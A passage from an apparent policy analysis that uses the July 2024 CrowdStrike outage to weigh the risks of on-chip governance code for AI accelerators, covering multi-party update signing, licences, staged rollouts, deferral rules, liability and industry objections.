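| Write and sign | CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike |
| Force | Nobody | CrowdStrike, for all customers at once | CrowdStrike, for "system critical" files, which customers cannot pause |
| Defer | Customers, by one or two versions | Nobody | Customers, by up to 72 hours or, for most files, by pausing them |

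If customers had had these settings in July 2024, a one-hour delay would not have protected them, because CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file. A two-hour delay would have, but only because other customers received the file first. If every customer had chosen two hours, the file would have reached all of them at 06:09 instead of 04:09, unless CrowdStrike's own machines or the early-access group had revealed the fault.

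Customers can probably also stop updates to "system critical" files, despite the ban on pausing them, by *pinning* a file to a particular version. Pinning is available in every category, and a pinned file does not update automatically. A regulator who sets a maximum delay for governance code would have to check every setting that could stop an update.

### Several signatures instead of one

CrowdStrike alone decided what its customers' machines would accept. Rival governments would be unlikely to give one company that power over chips that enforce a treaty between them. In their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. For example, if k is 5 and n is 7, any five of seven governments could change the rules. The chip's check works like this:

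```
approved = empty set
for each signature on the update:
    if the signer is one of the n parties
       and the signature matches the update's fingerprint:
        add the signer to approved     # signing twice counts once
accept the update if approved has at least k members
```

Raising k, the number of signatures required, makes a malicious update harder to pass because a thief has to steal more keys, but it also makes updates easier to block. With n parties, blocking an update takes n − k + 1 refusals, so if five of seven parties must sign, three can block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few, because if two of the seven refuse, the other five can still sign.

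The table shows the trade-off for seven parties. The last column is based on the assumption that each party is unreachable 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block an update | Chance that an urgent repair lacks signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | Almost none |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 30% |

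Aarne and Petrie nevertheless base their analysis on a small group of major states that must all sign. They expect each state to insist on a veto, because without one, the others could, for instance, slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. But unanimity takes time, and the state most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules are. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules could also refuse to sign anything, so that its rivals' chips stopped when the current version expired. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group extend the current version.

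Petrie and Aarne also let an update change the list of signers. If a new list contains typing errors in three of the seven keys, only four parties can produce valid signatures, so no later update can pass, including one to correct the list. The chip can prevent this by requiring five signatures from the new list, as well as five from the old one, before it switches.

### Forcing an update through a licence

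A signature lets a chip install an update but does not make the owner install it. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is enough for chips that only attest to how their owners use them, because the attestation identifies the rules a chip is running. But if a chip has to enforce new rules, its owner could avoid them by not installing the update. Petrie and Aarne would therefore put a minimum firmware version in each licence. A chip with older firmware could not use the licence and would halt when its current one expired.

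The licence issuer can thus force an update, even if other parties sign the code. This means that an error by the issuer can cause a failure even when nobody has signed faulty code. If the parties have approved version 7 and the issuer's staff enter 8 as the minimum by mistake, every chip counts as out of date. To guard against this, a chip could apply a new minimum only if the licence includes the k signatures for that version, and otherwise keep the old minimum.

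### Five signatures on the July 2024 file

Signatures show who approved an update, not whether it works, however many are required. If Falcon had required signatures from five of seven parties in July 2024, and those parties had relied on CrowdStrike's validator, they would all have signed, because the validator had approved the file. Every computer would then have verified the signatures, installed the file and crashed.

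More signers help if they test separately. Suppose that each of the seven parties has an even chance of finding a certain fault, and refuses to sign if it does. The file still gets five signatures if at least five parties miss the fault, which has a probability of

(21 + 7 + 1) ÷ 128 ≈ 23 per cent

If a party that finds the fault also tells the others, the file passes only if all seven miss it, a 1 in 128 chance. The parties should therefore have to publish their test results, including those that led them to refuse. But if all seven run the same tests, the chance that they all miss the fault remains 50 per cent.

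Petrie and Aarne suggest that updates to the whole system might need a large majority, while a smaller majority could approve changes to a parameter file within a set range. CrowdStrike's July file held only data and had passed validation, so it might have qualified for this lighter route. CrowdStrike treated such files as "not code" and released them to everyone at once, and a lighter route for parameters could lead to the same habit.

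Petrie and Aarne's proposal reduces only the number of signatures, however, and does not cover how to test either kind of update. Still sending every parameter file to a small group of chips first, however few signatures it needs, can avoid the danger.

A fixed range also makes testing easier. If a parameter can take 1,000 values, the manufacturer can test them all before the parties approve the range. Five such parameters have 10¹⁵ combinations, but the manufacturer can at least test the 32 that use the highest or lowest value of each. A list of permitted operators has no comparable range, so the lighter route suits it less well. The parties also need to choose the range carefully, because if the limit on training runs may lie anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, the smaller majority can change it by a factor of 100.

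### A signature that depends on results

Petrie and Aarne allow the chip to impose other conditions besides signatures. One condition could be evidence that the update has worked on other chips:

1. Five parties sign a first permission, which names the update's fingerprint and the chips in the first ring.
2. Those chips install the update. Each then reports, with attestation, which version it is running, for how long, and whether it has halted.
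3. The manufacturer publishes the results. Five parties sign a second permission, which contains the fingerprints of the update and the results.
4. All other chips refuse the update without the second permission.

In July 2024, the first machines to receive the update would have crashed and stopped reporting, so nobody would have had good results to sign. The manufacturer could not have skipped the signing step to save time, because customers' machines would have enforced it.

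The second permission still depends on people reading the results honestly. To reduce that risk, the chip could check the reports itself and require, for instance, 3,000 from healthy chips at several operators. But a rule built into the chip can also block a good update. If the chips in the first ring lost their connection, their reports would not arrive, and the parties would need a way to name replacements.

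### Stolen keys and coerced signers

An attacker who can send updates can deliberately cause the kind of outage that CrowdStrike caused by accident. Besides the secure download and fingerprint checks described earlier, CrowdStrike keeps its channel files in a folder that only administrators can change, and its driver raises an alert if anybody modifies them outside the normal update process.

These measures make it hard for an outsider to insert a false file, but the sensor gets both the file and its fingerprint from CrowdStrike's cloud, so an attacker who controlled the cloud could supply a false file with a matching fingerprint. A signature made with a key on a separate, offline machine would be harder to forge. The folder protection does little to stop the owner of a smuggled chip, who administers the server. CrowdStrike acknowledges that a hostile network proxy can block its updates,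 although it cannot replace them. An owner can therefore always defer an update by cutting the connection, unless a licence eventually runs out.

The format of CrowdStrike's files limits what an attacker could do with them. The interpreter can only compare text with patterns in a fixed sequence, and the files cannot add instructions or do general arithmetic. An attacker could still write a rule that labelled a harmless program as malicious. A chip's parameter files should be at least as limited, so that somebody who steals the keys for the lighter route can change numbers but not the code.

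Signing an update does not help if an attacker alters the software before it is signed. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had planted malicious code in SolarWinds's network monitoring product Orion while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the altered software and sent it out as an ordinary update. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed it. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a ring with a three-day bake time would not have exposed it.

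Seven parties who all signed the same finished file would have made the same mistake. Petrie and Aarne want the software that checks the rules to be open source. Each party could then compile the source code on its own machines and sign only if its result has the same fingerprint as the others'. An attacker would have to break into several build systems in the same way, or hide the malicious code in source code that everybody can read.

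A government might also order a company to sign an update containing a hidden off-switch. Under a five-of-seven rule, four other parties would still have to agree. But this protection fails if the manufacturer's key alone can replace the firmware that counts the signatures. Secure boot on today's chips typically relies on the manufacturer's signature, so the five-of-seven check would have to cover the start-up code too.

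A coerced or dishonest party might secretly sign a second, more lenient update. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature easily proves that a party signed an update, but that it is hard to prove that a party did not sign one. That proof would probably require evidence from every device that holds the party's key. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each key in a device that numbers everything it signs. A secret signature would then leave a gap in the numbering, or the device would refuse to issue two conflicting approvals.

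### The deadline and the right to wait

A regulator fixing a security hole wants every chip patched by a set date, but an operator who remembers the July 2024 outage wants to see the update work elsewhere first. The June version of the Chip Security Act leaves such matters to the Commerce Department's rules.

Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the length of the licence determines how long an operator can delay an update. A three-month licence, their example, allows a delay of up to three months. With 90-day licences renewed 7 days early, one operator would have to install a required update within a week, while another could wait nearly three months, depending only on their renewal dates. A fairer licence would state the date on which the update becomes mandatory, so that all operators had the same notice.

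Operators rarely need a long delay to find a convenient time to install an update, since long training runs such as Meta's already include planned stops for firmware upgrades. A delay is more useful for learning from other people's failures, which usually takes days or weeks.

A state may also delay an update to gain an unfair advantage. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that quietly delays a stricter update until its rivals have installed it, and is then the only one that can break the new rules. The parties could prevent this by updating the same share of each state's chips in every ring of the rollout.

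The rules could combine a deadline with a *maximum deferral*, which might let each operator wait up to 14 days after the update reaches its ring. CrowdStrike's 72-hour limit is similar but shorter. Operators in the first rings could not have this right, because some operators must install the update first, so the regulator might pay them or reduce their licence fees.

Urgent repairs need an *emergency path* with a shorter wait, perhaps two days. But every update could start to look urgent, as CrowdStrike's rule updates did, so the regulator could limit emergency updates to a few a year and require the full five signatures and a published reason for each. Most operators would accept the short wait for an update that fixed a hole attackers were already using.

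The regulator could also start the period for installing an update only when the manufacturer publishes its test evidence, including the size of each ring, the waiting times, and how many chips halted and why. CrowdStrike and Microsoft do not publish ring sizes, so their customers cannot judge whether waiting longer is worthwhile. An operator who found a fault on its own machines could submit the evidence to an independent laboratory. If the laboratory confirmed the fault, the issuer could grant a temporary exception, which nobody else could use because each licence names one chip.

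### Who paid for the outage

The powers to force and defer updates also affect who should pay when an update fails. Delta Air Lines brought the most prominent case, suing CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. According to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), Delta says it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights.

ITPro's *Delta sues CrowdStrike for $500 million in damages* quotes Delta's complaint that CrowdStrike "forced untested and faulty updates to its customers". Delta argues that a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault, which is very probably true if the computer ran an affected sensor and had some named-pipe activity. The complaint also alleges breach of contract, gross negligence, fraud and *computer trespass*, broadly the use of somebody's computer without authority. The trespass claim raises the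 question of whether a customer who buys self-updating software has agreed to every update.

SecurityWeek's *Incident Response* reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put the company's liability below $10 million. That is 2 per cent of the loss Delta claims and probably reflects a limit in their contract. On 16 May 2025 the Georgia judge dismissed part of the case but let Delta pursue most of it. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to CrowdStrike's annual report of that month. No court had yet decided whether CrowdStrike owed Delta anything.

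Other claimants have had less success. CrowdStrike's shares lost $25 billion in value in the 11 days after the outage, and shareholders sued the company, accusing it of misleading them about its testing. A federal judge dismissed their case in January 2026, and they did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

Airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike over the outage lost in June 2025. The judge applied the federal Airline Deregulation Act, which CrowdStrike explains overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even though CrowdStrike is a software company. A panel of the federal appeals court also rejected the case, and Chiem (2026), in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, reported in June 2026 that the passengers had asked the full court to reconsider. In September 2026 a passenger asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Curley (2026),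 in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*.

CrowdStrike's expenses from the outage were $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million the following year, after expected insurance payments. The total, about $178 million, is roughly 3 per cent of Parametrix's estimate of the Fortune 500's losses, and the company does not say how much of it reached customers. CrowdStrike described its settlement offers to certain customers as immaterial and said its insurance would cover them. It separately offered customers "commitment packages", but the note does not include their cost.

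The customers therefore probably bore most of the loss, apart from what their insurers paid. United Airlines may be an exception. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that in 2026 the airline's insurer refused to pay and told a court that third parties had already compensated the airline in full, though the insurer has a financial interest in making that argument.

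### When a government requires the code

Delta could have bought a competing product instead of Falcon, but an operator whose chips must carry governance code has no such choice. The operator may have no contract with the company that wrote the code, because many chips reach their users inside another company's servers. The manufacturer could also argue that it was only following the regulator's orders.

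Suing the regulator would be difficult too. American law allows some negligence claims against the federal government, but not claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. A court might treat a mistyped threshold as ordinary negligence and the choice of a two-day deadline as policy, though either could cause as much damage. A federal chip law might also override state-law claims, as the Airline Deregulation Act did in the passengers' case.

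Requiring five signatures would spread the responsibility further, because each party could say that its signature alone did not release the faulty update. A party that refused to sign an urgent repair might also cause harm, and suing it for not signing would be harder than suing it for signing.

A law that requires governance code could settle these questions in advance by making whoever holds a power pay for its misuse. The manufacturer would pay for faults in the firmware, and the regulator would pay for faults in its lists and licences. Operators would bear the loss only if they missed the deadline for installing a working update. Early-ring operators would need full compensation because they take the risk for everyone else.

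A levy on chips could fund the payments. In the earlier example of a faulty list of operators, about 400,000 chips stopped. If each stayed idle for a day and its computing time was worth $2 an hour, the owners would lose

400,000 × 24 × $2 = $19.2 million

A levy of $20 on each of the million chips in the fleet would cover that, but not the losses of those who depended on the chips. In the 2024 outage, losses of this kind were the larger part of the damage. Delta lost far more from cancelled flights than its crashed computers were worth.

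## Whether the outage is a reason to keep such code out of AI chips

A levy could pay owners for lost computing time, but a government could avoid the bill by never requiring the code. The argument for leaving it out has four premises:

1. Complex code will sooner or later ship with a fault.
2. In privileged code, a fault can stop the whole machine.
3. When one supplier updates every machine from a centre, the machines stop at about the same time.
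4. When the law requires the code, owners cannot get rid of it.

Governments should therefore not require such code on AI chips.

The July 2024 outage is an example of everything on this list except the legal requirement, since CrowdStrike's customers were free to drop Falcon.

Even if all four premises are true, opponents of governance code still have to show that its failures would do more harm than the code does good. American law requires airbags in new cars, and airbags can fail too. Inflators from Takata, a Japanese supplier, could burst and throw metal at the driver, and carmakers recalled about 67 million of them in the United States. The government kept the requirement because airbags save far more people than those inflators killed. The likely harm from governance code depends on how far each premise holds for a particular piece of code.

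### What the chip industry has argued

Two industry statements contain parts of this argument. Neither mentions the CrowdStrike outage.

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) shortly after China's internet regulator summoned the company over its H20 chip. Nvidia argues that a built-in control for disabling GPUs would be a "single point of failure", a component whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. It compares including such a control to a car dealer keeping a remote for the parking brake of a car it has sold. Nvidia says good security uses several layers of protection, so that no one weakness can shut a system down.

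Nvidia calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The outage supports a broader version of this objection, because a single point of failure can also fail by accident, though this is an inference that Nvidia does not draw. Nvidia also objects that a hardwired switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", but CrowdStrike's customers suffered from the opposite problem, because their supplier could change the software so easily.

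The statement also lists machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Most of these machines would fall outside the CNAS design and the June text of the Chip Security Act, which are about data-centre AI chips. A hospital would be at risk mainly if it sent its scans to a data centre for analysis. Readers who remember the disruption at hospitals and airports in July 2024 may still find this list the most persuasive part of the statement.

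Nvidia cites the response to Spectre and Meltdown as an example of good practice, saying that governments and industry acted "with speed and unity", but that response included faulty microcode from Intel.

The other statement came from John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the U.S. chip industry's trade association, in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). He opposed "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms and warned that rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips abroad. Calling the features "complex" and "unproven" comes close to saying that such code will ship with faults. But he does not say what would happen to a chip if a mechanism failed, and his main concerns are trust and competitiveness.

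Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but objects that a government mandate would create an impression of American control over the technology. The outage has no bearing on this objection, which would apply even if the mechanism were perfectly reliable.

### Small code that rarely changes

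Almost any program of useful size contains faults, so the premise that complex code will ship with a fault is hard to deny. How often a fault reaches customers depends on how often the supplier changes the code or its data. If each release has a probability *q* of containing a serious fault that every test misses, the chance of at least one such fault in *n* releases is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a security company sends out ten rule files a day, and one file in 10,000 can stop machines. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 31 per cent. If a chip maker releases governance firmware twice a year, and each release is ten times as likely as a rule file to contain such a fault, the yearly chance is only about 0.2 per cent.

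The advantage disappears if the firmware reads data that changes often. If a regulator published a new list of permitted operators every week, and each list was as risky as one of the rule files, the yearly chance would rise to about 0.7 per cent. With a new list every hour, it would be about 58 per cent. A designer who wants to avoid CrowdStrike's problem should therefore limit changes to the policy data as well as to the firmware.

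A licence check can also be much simpler than Falcon. More ambitious designs, such as one that recognises approved workloads, would be more complex, and their designers would want to update the code as AI developers changed their methods. Even simple code has to work with the rest of the firmware. The CrowdStrike crash happened because two components were built for different numbers of inputs, although each worked as its own programmer intended.

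Nvidia's historical example, the Clipper Chip, shows that code that never changes can still be wrong. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 for devices such as telephones, with a copy of each chip's key held for law enforcement to use. The chip sent a data field with each conversation so that officials could recover the encryption key, and the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything without a valid field. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the validity check was only 16 bits long, so a random field would pass one time in 65,536 and a user could keep trying until one did. The conversation then stayed encrypted, but officials could no longer recover the key from the field.

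Nvidia describes the flaws as a danger to users, but the one Blaze discovered let users escape the government's access and left their telephones working. That flaw is evidence that owners may defeat governance code, which is a different worry from the code disabling lawful owners' chips.

### Moving security software out of the Windows kernel

A fault in privileged code stops the machine, but some of the code may not need to be privileged. Since 2024, Microsoft has tried to reduce the amount of other companies' code in the Windows kernel. It met with the main security companies that September, tested a new platform with them in a private preview, and released it for Windows 11 in November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) gives the aim as "reducing reliance on kernel-mode components".

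Previously, a security company's own driver intercepted an operation, such as a program opening a file, and could ask the company's user-mode program for a decision while the operation waited. *The Windows Endpoint Security Platform From the Outside* (Adrian, 2026) explains that a product can now compile its rules into *decision graphs*, which are roughly flow charts of tests, and hand them to a driver called wesp.sys. For example, a graph might check whether a file belongs to Windows, then whether the program trying to change it is a known one, and then block the change. The kernel runs these tests itself before the operation goes ahead.

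Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform* describes the project as moving security products out of the kernel. The companies' code does move out, but their rules still run in the kernel, in wesp.sys, a driver that Microsoft supplies. If wesp.sys lacked a bounds check, as CrowdStrike's interpreter did, a bad rule from any company could crash Windows, and every company's customers would have the flaw on their computers. However, engineers can concentrate their testing on this one interpreter, whereas in 2024 each security company had its own.

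The platform also deals with the repeated crashes at start-up. According to IlSoftware.it, Windows can recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up. The site adds that threat detection will now depend more on a central Windows component, which may make security companies less independent.

Adoption has only begun. The first version covers files, running programs, the Registry (the database of Windows settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of system resources. Network connections are not on the list. The suppliers gave these dates:

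| Product | Planned support for the new platform |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender Antivirus Free, Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft Defender | First quarter of 2027, as a preview |
| ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI products | First half of 2027 |

CrowdStrike presents the platform as an addition to Falcon's kernel protections and does not plan to replace them all, so a new fault in Falcon's driver could still crash a computer in 2027.

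Security companies have practical reasons for wanting kernel access. Sophos' *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024), published after Microsoft's September meeting, explains why the company had five kernel drivers on Windows. Drivers let its product see activity almost as it happens and block a malicious action before it takes effect. They also make the product harder to disable, even after an attacker has compromised part of the operating system. Sophos had an interest in not rewriting its software, but giving up these abilities would be a real loss. An attacker who becomes the computer's administrator can stop an ordinary program far more easily than a driver. Sophos is nevertheless among the first to adopt the platform, which suggests that it can now do at least part of this work without a driver of its own.

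Microsoft has also blamed European regulators for the presence of other companies' drivers. In July 2024 a spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft could not close off its operating system as Apple does, because of a 2009 understanding with the European Commission. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security arrangements within competition law, and that the company had never raised security concerns about the understanding.

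The 2009 text favors the Commission in this dispute. Microsoft undertook to let other companies' security products use the same Windows interfaces as its own, but it did not promise access to the kernel itself. It could therefore have moved every security product to user mode, as long as it moved Defender too. The undertaking did make it difficult to remove only competitors' products from the kernel. The Commission left this undertaking informal, although it made Microsoft's promises about web browsers binding on the same day. Apple, which had made no such promise, began moving security products out of the Mac's kernel in 2019.

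Nobody has a comparable right to put code into Nvidia's firmware, since Nvidia writes or approves all of it. A government could change that by requiring a module from a separate contractor. The manufacturer would then be in the position Microsoft was in in July 2024, with another company's privileged code in its product and no control over how that code was tested. It would be safer for the manufacturer to write the module to a public specification and for outsiders to inspect it.

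### Beside the data path or on it

Designers of AI chips have a choice similar to Microsoft's, between a *passive monitor* and an *interlock*. A passive monitor only observes the chip, for example by reading counters or receiving a copy of network traffic. An interlock sits on the path that data must take and lets data through only if it passes a check. An interlock is like a locked turnstile at a shop's entrance, while a passive monitor is like a camera that counts visitors, which can break without keeping customers out.

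Suppose that either device crashes once every 4,000 days (about 11 years) on average and takes a minute to restart. Most chips would be retired before their device crashed, but a cluster of 20,000 chips would have five crashes a day. With passive monitors, the regulator would lose five chip-minutes of observations a day out of 28.8 million.

With interlocks, the effect depends on what happens to the data during that minute. If the interlock drops the data, the training job fails and restarts from its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints and a 15-minute restart, five failures a day would set the job back nearly four hours. If the interlock holds the data until it has restarted, and the training software tolerates the wait, the job loses about five minutes a day. The manufacturer can test for this in advance by deliberately crashing the interlock during a large job.

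A monitor is passive only if its failure cannot affect the chip. CrowdStrike wrote the July 2024 rules to collect information, but they crashed computers because the code that read them ran in the kernel. To be passive, a monitor on a chip would need its own processor and memory, and permission to read the chip's counters but not to write to the rest of the chip.

Sophos's reasons also apply here. A passive monitor can detect a violation but cannot prevent it, and the operator can easily remove or deceive a monitor on the server. Attestation reduces deception, but prevention still requires a component on the data path, such as Petrie's security blocks, which are interlocks. The crash risk is therefore hard to eliminate from enforcement code.

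### What a mandate adds to updates that already exist

Chip makers already distribute signed firmware, and a faulty or malicious version could halt chips even without a governance mandate. The relevant question is therefore how much risk a mandate would add.

At present, each operator of an Nvidia server chooses when to install new firmware. A faulty release reaches those who install early, and the rest can wait. Suppose a fleet has a million chips, installations are spread evenly over the permitted time, and the manufacturer discovers a fault and withdraws the release after three days, with no staged rollout.

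| How operators get the update | Share of chips with the fault after 3 days | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| They install it when convenient, over 90 days | 3% | about 33,000 |
| A rule gives them 14 days | 21% | about 214,000 |
| The supplier sends it to all chips at once | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Deadlines and automatic delivery make the failures simultaneous, which central signing alone does not do. A government that required governance code would probably want a deadline. Releasing updates in rings can slow the spread again, but the regulator would have to write the rings into its rules.

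Licences add a danger that today's firmware does not have, because a chip can stop when its licence expires even if it has received no faulty update. An attacker could halt a fleet with seven-day licences by keeping the issuer offline for a week, without stealing a key or breaking into a single chip. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure fits this case well, although it was about hardware switches.

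A location check adds less risk, because it has no expiry date that stops the chip and the existing firmware channel can deliver it. Its extra risk comes mostly from the new code itself and from whatever deadline the Commerce Department sets.

### The owner's way out

Owners of AI chips had little choice about firmware even before anyone proposed a mandate. Operators who distrust Nvidia's firmware cannot install someone else's. They can stay on an old version, buy a competitor's chips next time, or complain and hope that Nvidia wants to keep their business.

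Governance code with licences would prevent customers from using the old version. If the rule applied to all manufacturers, customers could not avoid it by switching to another one. The loss of competition may matter most in the long run. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike had to worry about losing customers, and it gave them more control over updates within weeks. A regulator that publishes a faulty list does not face that risk. Laws can create other incentives, such as compensation and a duty to publish test results, but only if legislators include them.

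A supplier can also impose a requirement, and for a small cloud company, a condition from the dominant supplier may be as hard to avoid as a law. In December 2025 TRT World quoted Nvidia's description of its monitoring tool as a "customer-installed software agent". That matched the August statement, in which Nvidia supported monitoring tools that work with the user's knowledge and consent. A year later it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for certain foreign cloud companies. They still know about the software, but they can refuse it only by giving up Nvidia's chips.

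The Chip Security Act could leave chip owners some choice, since Commerce may accept audits in place of governance code. A company worried about faulty firmware could submit to audits instead, if Commerce's rules allowed it.

### Where chips and office computers differ

Repair would probably be much easier on AI chips than on the computers in the 2024 outage. If all 8.5 million of those computers had needed a 15-minute visit, technicians would have spent more than 2 million hours on them. Many were in offices, shops and airports, far from anyone who knew how to repair them. A million accelerators, at eight to a server, would occupy only 125,000 servers, in data centres with permanent technical staff. An operator with 2,500 chips at a site could send a repair to all of its roughly 310 servers at once through their management controllers. Operators of large clusters also expect failures and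 keep spare machines. These advantages don't help if the chip rejects the repair or the problem is a missing licence.

The CrowdStrike outage crashed less than 1 per cent of Windows computers, because most organisations used other security products. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI accelerators, so a fault in its governance code could affect a far larger share of them. The few companies that operate these chips can repair them quickly, but each company serves thousands of businesses, and a customer who moves to another cloud company will probably find the same chips there. The chips in a large training job also depend on one another, so even a rare fault can disrupt the whole job.

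Some lawful owners will also look like violators. In July 2024 every customer with a crashed computer deserved help, but after a faulty list stopped chips, a regulator would receive appeals from both honest operators and smugglers. Reinstating everyone quickly would reactivate the smugglers' chips too, while checking each owner first would prolong the outage for the honest ones.

The political effects would also differ. An airline whose computers crashed in 2024 could learn within hours that the cause was an accident. If an American regulator's mistake halted thousands of chips in another country, that country's government might suspect a deliberate act, and an apology from Washington would not settle the matter. China became suspicious of the H20 without any failure. A mistaken stop could therefore do the lasting damage to trust that Neuffer warned about, even if engineers restored the chips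 the same day.

### The argument applied to reporting code

The concern about stopped machines mostly doesn't apply to reporting code, because the chips keep computing when an agent like Fleet Intelligence crashes. The outage therefore gives little reason to leave reporting code out, as long as most of it stays outside the firmware.

A location check needs some code inside the chip to answer the landmark server. This code reads messages from outside the chip, so a malformed one could do harm. The manufacturer can make the code accept only messages of one fixed length, and should also limit how many requests the chip answers per minute so that a flood of them cannot slow the chip's main work. Code this small could be proved correct.

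Nvidia's experience with Fleet Intelligence weakens the industry's "untested" objection, but it provides little evidence of how the tool performs when an operator tries to mislead it.

Opponents can also argue that a reporting requirement is a step toward enforcement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, responds that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that they are not required. Foster's planned licensing bill gives opponents some grounds for worry. However, the CrowdStrike outage offers no evidence about what legislators will want next.

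### The argument applied to enforcing code

All four premises largely hold for code that can stop a chip. The code must be privileged and sit on the data path, a licence can expire across the whole fleet at once, and the owner must not be able to remove the code. The remaining dispute is whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Suppose that a fault stops a million chips for one day every ten years. At $2 an hour, the lost computing time is worth $48 million, or about $4.80 per chip per year. If the people who depend on the chips lose a hundred times as much, their losses come to $480 per chip per year, just under 3 per cent of the $17,520 of computing that a chip could supply in a year. If the fault happened every year, that share would be 27 per cent, and few buyers would accept it. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody yet knows the failure rate or the losses of dependants.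 A proposal's supporters would need to measure both.

The benefit of such code depends on whether reporting and ordinary law enforcement could do the same job. When a cloud company in a cooperative country moves chips without permission, its government can send inspectors, impose fines or block further sales, so code that stops the chips adds little. It adds more when the chips have reached a country that will not cooperate, or when a violation, such as a forbidden training run, finishes before inspectors arrive.

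If those are the cases that justify enforcement, not every chip needs the code. CNAS proposed starting with exports to places where diversion is likely. If 50,000 chips out of a million carried the code, a fault could stop at most 5 per cent of the fleet, and hospitals and laboratories elsewhere would be unaffected. Engineers could also collect several years of failure records before anyone proposed a wider requirement.

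This caution would burden the buyers in those places. They would get the same chips as everyone else, but would depend on a licence server that could fail or refuse them. Some would be lawful companies that could choose other suppliers, including Chinese ones that need no permission from Washington. Neuffer's objection about trust applies most strongly to these customers, and even perfect reliability would answer only part of it.
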